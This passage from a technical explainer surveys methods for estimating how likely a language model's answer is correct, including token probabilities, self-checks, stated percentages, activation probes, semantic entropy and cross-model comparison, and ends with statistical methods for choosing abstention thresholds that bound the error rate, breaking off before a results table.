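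Averaging over the whole derivation doesn't solve this, because most tokens in a derivation are easy to predict and one bad step barely changes the average. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with eight Qwen and Gemma models on four maths tests. It measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. For score C in the table of ten questions, this is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 90%, or about 28%. In the paper, the average error was 39% for the length-normalized score and 42% for the mean.

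These figures probably overstate the problem on easy questions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the error of the mean was 45% on a test where the model got 80% of answers right, and 44% on one where it got 14% right. If the score always stays near 95%, errors of that size occur only when about half the scored answers are wrong, so Li and colleagues seem to have scored roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

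A different kind of score reduced the average error to 13%. A second model rereads the derivation, and the program counts the tokens at which the two models' predictions strongly disagree. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by nine percentage points for each such token, to a minimum of 5%. The developer has to run a second model and use a small set of solved problems to decide what counts as strong disagreement.

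### Asking the model whether its answer is true

A model can also judge its own finished answer. In the version used in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the program sends the question and answer back to the model, asks for the single word "True" or "False", and reads the probabilities at the first position of the reply. The score is

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

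If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The method comes from Kadavath and colleagues. "True" may correspond to several tokens, for example with a leading space or in capitals, so the program in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up their probabilities.

The self-check requires token probabilities and one extra call, in which the model rereads the question and answer but writes only one word. But the score should depend less on the answer's wording. "Fleming" and "It was Alexander Fleming" make the same claim, so the model should judge them about equally likely to be true.

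*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares the methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the self-check had a calibration error of 32 to 34%, depending on the prompt, compared with 38% for the averaged log-probability and 58% for the sum. For Phi-2, a small older model, the error was 6 to 8% for the self-check and about 13% for both alternatives. The self-check was better in each case, but DeepSeek's self-check scores were still off by about a third on average, too much to use them in place of p.

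A model also checks an answer with the same knowledge that produced it. If it repeats a common misconception from its training text, it will probably call the misconception true.

### Asking for a percentage

A stated percentage requires only text, so it works with any chatbot. This is useful because commercial interfaces often restrict access to token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out. The program adds a request such as "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" and extracts the number from the reply. This takes a few extra tokens if the request is part of the original prompt, or a short second call if it comes afterwards.

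The confidence scores that models state cluster near the top of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common scores made up 78 to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95% confidence, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

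Clustering limits which thresholds a developer can use. Even if a system accepts only the answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 100%, 21% of them are wrong. Answering that whole group pays only if the error penalty L is below about 3.8, and the score offers no way to pick out a safer part of it. (Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for this model, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. With 79% accuracy at the top value and 78% overall, AUROC could hardly exceed 0.57.)

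Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three small open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than one reply in twenty, and that their confidence in wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROC for three mid-sized open models on 17 tasks. The table compares these results with those of Dai and Wang and Kumaran. All are for percentages from a single answer, without special training.

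| Models | Questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Dai and Wang) | Knowledge, maths, misconceptions | 0.88 | 8% |
| Four models, reasoning off (Kumaran) | Multiple choice | 0.51–0.68 | – |
| Three reasoning models (Del and colleagues) | Maths | 0.71 | – |
| | Other science and technology | 0.74 | – |
| | Humanities | 0.69 | – |
| | Law alone | 0.57 | – |
| Qwen3-8B (Wang and colleagues) | Maths | 0.72 | 34% |
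| | General reasoning | 0.66 | 47% |

Differences between subjects within one study are as informative as differences between models. The three reasoning models' percentages reached 0.79 on business and engineering questions, which is good enough to be useful, but were not much better than chance on law, so a developer of a legal assistant can't rely on an average over many subjects.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than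 the random guesser. For GPT-5, more reasoning helped up to a point: it scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure the quality of the percentages alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of answers right, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual score was better, so its percentages helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Telling them apart was easier than usual because a quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

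Changing how a model is asked for its confidence can reduce clustering or its effects. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model they tried. On a measure where 1 means that the confidence report uses all the available information, the shorter scale raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79. Restricting the scale to 60–100 didn't spread out the reported values.

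If token probabilities are available, a program can use those for the digits of the stated percentage to calculate a weighted average. Suppose a model writes "95", but the first digit had a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, while the 5 was certain. The weighted average is 91. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-32B, this method reduced the share of scores falling on the five most common values from 92% to 1%. AUROC rose by only 0.9 percentage points over the plain percentage, so most of the benefit is a finer choice of thresholds. In these classification tasks, the plain percentage beat token probabilities by almost four points, the reverse of what Kumaran and Gabriel and Wang found. Neither score is reliably better, so a developer with access to both should test both.

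Training can improve the confidence percentages a model states, though it takes extra resources. In Kumaran's experiments, these percentages were better at predicting whether a model would later keep its answer than whether the answer was right, so they may measure something other than correctness.

### Probes on the network's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the answer will be right. To build one, a developer runs the model on a few hundred questions with known answers, saves the activations at one layer and one token, and marks each answer right or wrong. Logistic regression then fits a weight for each saved number and a constant b:

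p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of saved numbers, and w·h is their sum after each is multiplied by its weight. A probe requires access to the network's internal values, which in practice means using an open model or one's own. Once trained, it takes almost no compute to run. It also works on the last token of the question, so the system can send a doubtful question elsewhere before generating an answer.

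Probes can work well on the kind of question they were trained on. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so it doesn't fully explain the probe's performance.

The results are much less dependable on new questions. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemma-3-4B on nine medical question sets and five reading-comprehension sets. Medical probes had an average AUROC of 0.62 on their own set and 0.56 on other medical sets. Reading probes fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Probes tested on the other type of task averaged 0.50 and 0.49, which is chance. The worst medical case was a probe trained on exam questions and tested on telemedicine dialogues. Its AUROC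 was 0.38, so a system using it would have withheld right answers more readily than wrong ones.

Training on eight medical sets together and testing on the ninth raised the average to 0.63, and using only 250 of the 2,560 activations raised it to 0.69. But 250 activations picked at random gave 0.68, so the gain came mainly from leaving the probe less room to fit quirks of its training questions. Using too few dimensions weakens transfer to unfamiliar questions, which a test on familiar ones would miss. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), a probe with only two dimensions still beat chance on the trivia questions used for training, but transfer to questions about obscure facts weakened below 256 dimensions and vanished at 16.

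How well a probe transfers to a new dataset also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), transferred probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Transferred probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that baseline on average.

Some probes also work on questions unlike those they were trained on. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school maths problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), probes trained on trivia transferred better than competing methods to every other dataset except one of school maths problems. Transfer seems more likely between similar tasks, but the medical results show that a shared subject doesn't guarantee it. The useful test draws its questions from a source not used in training.

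### Uncertainty in the weights

The scores so far treat the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as fixed. Another approach is to estimate how much the output would vary among other weights that fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network does this by learning a probability distribution over its weights. Shorinwa and colleagues write that this method takes too much computation to use directly, and that the common approximations, such as training several networks, can give an inaccurate distribution.

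Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, published a cheaper approximation in October. They start from the trained weights and draw nearby ones from a bell curve, but only along the few directions in which the training loss curves most sharply. Along direction j, the variance is

σⱼ² = 1/(βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

where λⱼ is the curvature, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β sets how much the data count. Running the network with many such draws gives a spread of outputs. For a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, three directions were enough for the 90% intervals to cover at least 90% of the measurements set aside to choose that number.

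Their closest example to a chatbot is a generator with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. They measured how changing the weights altered its output, but did not test whether the uncertainty flagged errors. With three directions, the number of valid molecules per 10,000 fell from 8,692 to 4,435. Under the standard Bayesian choice of β, the number was 8,732, so the estimated uncertainty depends heavily on a setting the researcher picks.

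Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Highfield, a co-author of Coveney's, writes in his sympathetic account *How Science Works* (2026) that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. Each draw of the weights requires another run of the network, so even a successful version would take more compute than the other scores here.

### Which score to use

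To check how well any confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, and to correct its calibration, a developer needs questions with known answers from the intended subject. The table gives a starting point for each situation.

| Access and type of answer | Extra cost per answer | Score to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A few tokens | Stated percentage, on a 0–20 scale | Most answers share a few high values |
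| Text only, with money for more answers | One or more full answers | Stated percentage combined with agreement between answers | Long reasoning makes each answer expensive |
| Token probabilities, short answers without reasoning | None | First-token or length-normalized probability | Several possible wordings |
| Token probabilities, freely worded answers | One short call | "True" or "False" self-check | The model repeats its own misconception |
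| Token probabilities, need for fine thresholds | A few tokens | Stated percentage, averaged over its digit probabilities | Evidence comes from classification tasks |
| Full access to the network and a few hundred labelled questions | Almost none | Probe | Failure on new subjects or tasks |

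## Comparing several answers to the same question

A program can also estimate confidence by sampling several replies to the same question and comparing them. If the model is asked about the town hall from the previous section and each reply names a different architect, most of the replies must be wrong. If they all name the same one, the answer is more likely to be right, although the model may be repeating a mistake.

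### How semantic entropy works

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. In the version by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the program takes four steps:

1. It samples ten answers to the question.
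2. It puts answers that mean the same thing into one group.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(group) ln P(group).

The second step uses entailment to group the answers. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. A language model judges entailment using both the question and the answers, because "Paris" means "The capital of France is Paris" only in reply to a question like "What is the capital of France?" To reduce the number of comparisons, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

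Suppose ten replies about the town hall all use different wording. Six name William Harris, three name Walter Harris and one names Thomas Reed. If the interface doesn't return token probabilities, the program uses each group's share of the answers instead:

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.90 nats

If entropy is computed over exact wording, the ten replies count as ten different answers and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Ten differently worded replies that all credit Fleming with discovering penicillin would also have an entropy of 2.30 nats, although their semantic entropy is zero.

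Using token probabilities can give a somewhat different result. If the length-normalized probabilities in the three groups add up to 1.8, 0.6 and 0.1, scaling them to total 100% gives 72%, 24% and 4%, and the entropy is 0.71 nats. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

The grouping can go wrong. When Llama 2 Chat 70B answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some replies gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

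### Results on older and newer models

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school maths. The models answered in one sentence, without source texts, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were right. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The average was 0.69 for entropy based on the probabilities of exact wordings, 0.70 for a "True" or "False" self-check and 0.69 for a probe.

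Longer texts require more work, because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and differ on others. The same group had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with limited coverage online, and split the texts into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the group averaged the entropy across the six questions. This separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it took 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 per biography.

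Results on newer models are much weaker. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven tasks with 30 to 200 items each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, so on some tasks it was no better than chance.

Part of the problem was the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, rather than by entailment. One wrong digit in the amount on a cheque may barely change an embedding. On handwritten cheques, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, the value it would have if all the answers to each question fell into a single group. Von Neumann entropy, which used the same similarities without sorting answers into groups, reached 0.77.

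However, better grouping may not be enough. *BEACON* (2026), a detector that combines many signals, groups answers by entailment, but semantic entropy on its own still had an AUROC of only 0.60 on finance and law questions. Von Neumann entropy reached only 0.54 on these questions.

The sampling temperature also matters, because a higher temperature evens out the token probabilities and makes the answers vary more. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on features of the sampled answers and compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1.2. The higher temperature raised the average AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that require combining several facts, but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions. A developer therefore has to tune the temperature on the kind of question the system will answer.

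### A looser rule for grouping answers

Requiring entailment in both directions separates answers that differ only in detail. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris" and a long reply that also praises the city's history. The long reply entails the short one, but not vice versa.

Kaur and colleagues' method needs entailment in only one direction. An entailment model scores each pair of answers from 0 to 1 in both directions, and the program keeps the higher score. A new answer's score for a group is the average of its scores with all the group's members. The researchers expect averaging to be more robust than comparing the new answer with only one member, which can let an unrelated answer into the group.

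The program handles the answers in order, and the first one starts a group. Each later answer joins the group for which it has the highest score, unless that score is below

α / (α + number of groups)

in which case it starts a new group. Kaur and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the bar is 0.33 when there is one group, 0.20 when there are two and 0.14 when there are three. The rule comes from a statistical model called the Chinese restaurant process, in which each arriving customer sits at an occupied table or takes a new one. The customer's choice is random in that model, but this program always takes the option with the highest score.

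The published algorithm also passes the scores through a softmax, which replaces each score z with e^z divided by the sum of all the e^z terms. This doesn't affect the choice, because a higher z always gives a higher e^z and the divisor is the same for every option. For example, suppose an answer scores 0.25 and 0.10 for two existing groups, and the threshold for a new group is 0.20. Softmax turns these into 0.36, 0.31 and 0.34, so the answer joins the first group with or without softmax.

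The threshold falls as the number of groups grows, so the method merges answers more readily once they have begun to vary. An answer whose best score is 0.25, for example, starts a new group when there is one group but joins an existing group when there are two. This merging lowers the entropy of the very questions that should have high entropy.

Vague answers can also cause contradictory answers to be grouped together. Suppose the first three replies are "Paris", "a European city" and "Lyon". The second joins the first because "Paris" entails it. "Lyon" then scores about 0 with "Paris" and 1 with "a European city". Its average of 0.5 is above the threshold, so it joins the same group and the entropy is zero, even though "Paris" and "Lyon" contradict each other.

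Kaur and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, with 20 samples per question on Llama-2-13b and Mistral-7b. Values of α from 0.2 to 0.7 gave similar results. The table shows averages over the two models with GPT-4 as the grader, and includes EigV, a 2023 measure from Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The accuracies are averages over all possible cut-offs.

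| Questions and measure | Semantic entropy | Kaur and colleagues | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA: AUROC | 0.853 | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| CoQA: accuracy of answers kept | 84.6% | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| CoQA: accuracy of answers rejected (lower is better) | 59.5% | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| TriviaQA: AUROC | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.956 |
| TriviaQA: accuracy of answers kept | 84.7% | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| TriviaQA: accuracy of answers rejected (lower is better) | 37.7% | 36.3% | 36.3% |

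The new grouping improves on semantic entropy by less than one percentage point in the accuracy of the answers kept. EigV does slightly better still on both accuracy measures, and slightly worse on AUROC. With word overlap as the grader, the new method has the best average accuracy of answers kept on both sets. The choice of grader matters far more than any of these differences: Mistral-7b's accuracy on CoQA was 73% according to GPT-4, 45% by word overlap and 11% according to an entailment model. (Kaur and colleagues also use the groups to build sets of candidate answers with a statistical guarantee.)

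EigV doesn't sort the answers into groups. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of answers and divides each entry by the square root of the product of its row total and column total. EigV is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of the resulting table. For two answers with similarity s, this works out as

EigV = 2/(1 + s)

which is 1 if they mean the same, 2 if they have nothing in common and 1.33 if s is 0.5. It therefore acts as a count of distinct meanings that allows fractions. If the groups are perfectly separate, it ignores their sizes. Ten answers split 6–3–1 and ten split 4–3–3 both have an EigV of 3, while their semantic entropies are 0.90 and 1.09 nats.

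### What sampling costs

The table lists how much work each method takes for one question. The eleven answers for semantic entropy include an extra one that Farquhar and colleagues generated at a low temperature and used to judge the model.

| Method | Answers generated | Comparisons of meaning | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer check | 2 | 1 | Text |
| Matching five final answers | 5 | None | Text |
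| Semantic entropy | 11 | 18 to 90 entailment checks | Text, or token probabilities |
| Kaur and colleagues | 20 | 380 entailment scores | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | None after training | Network activations |

The number of entailment checks depends on how much the answers vary. If all ten agree, the program compares each of the last nine with one earlier answer in both directions, for a total of 18 checks. If all ten differ, it compares all 45 pairs in both directions, for a total of 90. *HEDGE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of answers. Entailment models can be much smaller than the model that answers the question, so generating the answers is usually the larger expense, especially with reasoning models. Generating them in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce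 that expense.

Two answers are enough for a simple check, such as the one Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA, but they miss many unstable errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, both of two samples will contain it in 81% of cases, all of five in 59% and all of ten in 35%. But a system that requires unanimity also withholds more right answers as the number of samples grows. An entropy limit can allow some disagreement. With ten samples, a limit of 0.4 nats accepts a 9–1 split (0.33 nats) and rejects an 8–2 split (0.50 nats). When Pawar and colleagues compared sample sizes from 3 to 20, ten gave the best average AUROC, though the best number varied by task.

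For numbers and multiple-choice letters, a program can compare final answers without an entailment model. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) did this with five samples per prompt and called the entropy of the answers "answer instability". The study gave 130 maths, multiple-choice and formatting tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 520 cases in total. The AUROC of answer instability ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across the models. Answer instability matched semantic entropy, but the study's version of semantic entropy also used exact matching, so the two measures were almost identical by construction.

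All five answers agreed in 421 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them. In the other 99 cases, the most common answer was wrong 61 times. A system that abstains whenever the answers disagree would have a coverage of 81% and a selective error rate of 9.5%, down from 19%. It would avoid 61 errors and lose 38 correct answers, which is worthwhile if the error penalty L is above 0.62 and neither refusals nor extra calls carry a penalty.

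Extra calls do cost something. At L = 1, the improvement is worth 23 correct answers over 520 cases, or 0.044 per case. Since each case needs four additional calls, a call must cost less than about 1% of the value of a correct answer. At L = 3, the limit rises to about 7%. (Both figures take the most common of the five answers as the alternative, and a single answer might be slightly less accurate.)

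Arana and colleagues repeated the same prompt for every sample, but Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing it between samples, as a form of cross-examination. An error that depends on the phrasing might then show up as disagreement between the answers, even if the model repeats it whenever the prompt stays the same. Writing the new versions takes at least one more model call, and a version that accidentally changes the question will cause false alarms.

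Once trained, a semantic entropy probe doesn't need repeated sampling. The developer samples several answers to each training question, calculates their semantic entropy and trains the probe to predict it from the network's activations. The training questions don't need known answers, because the entropy serves as the label. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the design to Kossen and colleagues, who aimed to reduce computation without making detection worse. Even a perfect probe would fail wherever semantic entropy fails, because it is trained only to predict that measure.

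### Errors that the model repeats

Comparing answers fails mainly when the model repeats the same error in every sample. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered "baseball" all three times it was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. The correct answer is football. When every answer agrees like this, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value. Farquhar and colleagues don't aim to detect these errors, only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

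*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The paper called an error consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's wrong main answer. It then tested several confidence scores on consistent errors and on varying errors, each set mixed with an equal number of right answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, SciQ (school science) and TriviaQA.

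| Score | Consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| "True" or "False" self-check | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Of the three untrained scores, semantic entropy is the best at detecting varying errors in nearly every case and the worst at detecting consistent errors in most cases. It can do worse than chance on consistent errors because they almost always have zero entropy. A consistent error then ties with every equally stable right answer and looks safer than every right answer whose samples vary.

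Estimates of how common these errors are differ widely, partly because researchers define repetition differently.

| Study | Models | What counts as repetition | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darshan and colleagues | Four models of 7–8 billion parameters | At least two of three answers share enough words | 16–77% |
| Darshan and colleagues | The same four | At least two of three answers entail each other | 7–56% |
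| Arana and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 models | All five final answers match | 40% |
| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B | All answers have similar embeddings | 39–99% |

The highest figure, 99%, comes from summaries of financial texts that Pawar and colleagues filled with similar names and numbers. Comparing the summaries by their embeddings may have missed real differences. The 40% from Arana and colleagues is easier to interpret because it comes from exact matches, but it is based on only 101 errors.

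Larger models don't seem to make fewer consistent errors. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied from answer to answer became much rarer with size, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. This may help explain why semantic entropy does worse on newer models, although the studies also used different questions and grouping methods.

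Token probabilities from the answers already generated can catch some repeated errors without extra model calls. Pawar and colleagues compute a score by adding the average entropy of the candidates for each token to the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities. When all of a question's answers fell into one group, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven tasks. The score still missed many errors, since 21 to 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the task, scored lower than the median right answer.

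On GPT-5.4, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. Only the variance contributed to the combined score, because the interface returned one candidate per token. A developer who already samples several answers should therefore save the answers' token probabilities if the interface provides them.

### Asking a different model

Models with different training often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. On the rest, Llama was right, wrong in another way or inconsistent, so comparing the two models' answers would often reveal a disagreement.

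Darshan and colleagues gave the same 600 questions to two models, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 275 of them. Of those, Dream gave varying wrong answers on 181, repeated a wrong answer on 67, and answered correctly at least once in three replies on 27. Dream was therefore much more useful for raising doubt about LLaDA's answers than for correcting them.

One reply from the second model may not be enough to reveal an error. When asked for the title of Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times instead of *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. Dream gave three different wrong answers, one of them also *Bleak House*, so comparing one reply from each model could have shown agreement. Disagreement can also cast doubt on correct answers. Dream was wrong in all three replies on 25 (11%) of the 219 questions that LLaDA got right at least once.

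Tan and colleagues found a way to use a second model without having it generate anything. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its activations estimates the chance of an error. The program then combines this with the estimate from a probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

A set of questions with known answers determines the weight λ. The second probe raised AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other, AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

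Even a small second model can help detect consistent errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and using a 70-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 0.879. But the larger model's probe reached 0.874 on its own, so most of that gain came from replacing the first model's estimate rather than from combining the two. A developer who can run the larger model on every question should also test whether that model answers the questions better.

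## Choosing a threshold that holds an error rate

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to turn a confidence score into a decision, which is to calibrate the score and then have the system abstain whenever it falls below a threshold. Both steps need a calibration set, made up of questions with known answers that the developer sets aside. The developer runs the finished system on these questions, records each answer's score and marks the answer right or wrong.

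### Recalibrating the score

Platt scaling corrects a poorly calibrated score by fitting a curve

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a·s + b))

where s is the raw score, and a and b are the values that best fit the right and wrong answers in the calibration set. Temperature scaling has a single setting, T, and divides the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), by it. With T = 2, 99% becomes 91%, 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%.

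Temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%, so it can't correct the scores of answers that have 60% confidence but are usually wrong. It also leaves a stated 100% unchanged, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. This matters for models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often stated 100%. Platt scaling, applied directly to the stated percentage, avoids both problems.

Both methods keep the answers in the same order if a is positive, so they don't change discrimination. A developer can then apply the decision rule directly to the recalibrated score, so that at L = 3 the model answers whenever the score exceeds 75%.

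Limiting the selective error rate is different from setting a minimum confidence for each answer. If a system answers whenever its confidence is above 75%, perhaps only 8% of its answers will be wrong, because most may be much more likely to be right than the minimum requires. A system can also keep its error rate under 5% while giving some answers that have only a 60% chance of being right. A developer needs only the order of the scores to meet a limit on the error rate, so recalibration is optional.

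### Why the observed error rate is too low

Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of the answers given to be wrong, so they try many thresholds on the calibration set and keep the loosest one with an observed error rate of 5% or less. This favours thresholds whose error rate happened to be low on those questions.

For example, suppose 20 thresholds each accept 100 answers and have a true error rate of 10%. Each has about a 6% chance of showing five errors or fewer. If the results were independent, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one of the 20 did so. Real thresholds share many of their accepted answers, so the chance is lower than that, but still above 6%.

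In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) tried to keep a Gemini Pro model's wrong answers to at most 10% of all TriviaQA questions. When they chose a log-probability threshold using the error rate observed on 20 calibration questions, the model answered 14% of new questions wrongly, on average over ten random calibration sets. With 800 calibration questions, it answered 6.6% wrongly.

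### How many answers a claim needs

If a system's true error rate is r, the chance that n accepted answers are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of 59 answers contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.95%, because any higher rate would make that result less than 5% likely. This supports the claim "under 5%". Supporting "under 1%" takes 299 answers with no errors.

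With k errors among n accepted answers, the upper limit is the r that solves

P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the error rate is r) = 0.05

The upper limit on the error rate comes from the one-sided version of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *COIN* (2025), a method for setting abstention thresholds, also uses it. For example, two errors in 100 answers give an observed rate of 2% but an upper limit of 6.2%, so they don't support a claim that the true error rate is under 5%.

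| Errors among the accepted answers | Accepted answers needed for "under 5%" | Accepted answers needed for "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These are counts of accepted answers. A system that answers a quarter of its questions needs about 236 calibration questions to get 59 accepted answers. The questions must also be independent draws from those the system will face later, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten. (If the questions change after deployment, the limit no longer applies.)

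### Correcting for many thresholds

The exact limit is valid for a threshold that the developer fixed before looking at the results. The developer can do this by choosing the threshold on one set of questions and calculating the limit on another.

If there are too few questions to split, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, and the limit for n clean answers becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/n). Supporting "under 5%" then takes 117 clean answers instead of 59. With 100 thresholds it takes 149, so trying many more thresholds requires relatively few extra answers.

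Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5%. The developer sets an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, the strictest threshold often accepts very few answers. If it accepts fewer than 59, it can't pass a test for an error rate under 5%, even with no errors, and the procedure stops at the first test. The sequence should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough answers to be able to pass.

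### CIC

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method called CIC, which calculates an upper limit on the selective error rate at each threshold and picks the loosest threshold whose limit is within the target. If none qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable. The guarantee is that, with a probability the developer chooses, CIC either returns a threshold that meets the target or returns none.

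They tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. For each model they split the questions in half at random 100 times, chose a threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. The table gives results for five of the models on TriviaQA, with a 5% target and the exact limit. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows the error penalty above which abstaining scores better than answering everything, if abstaining carries no penalty.

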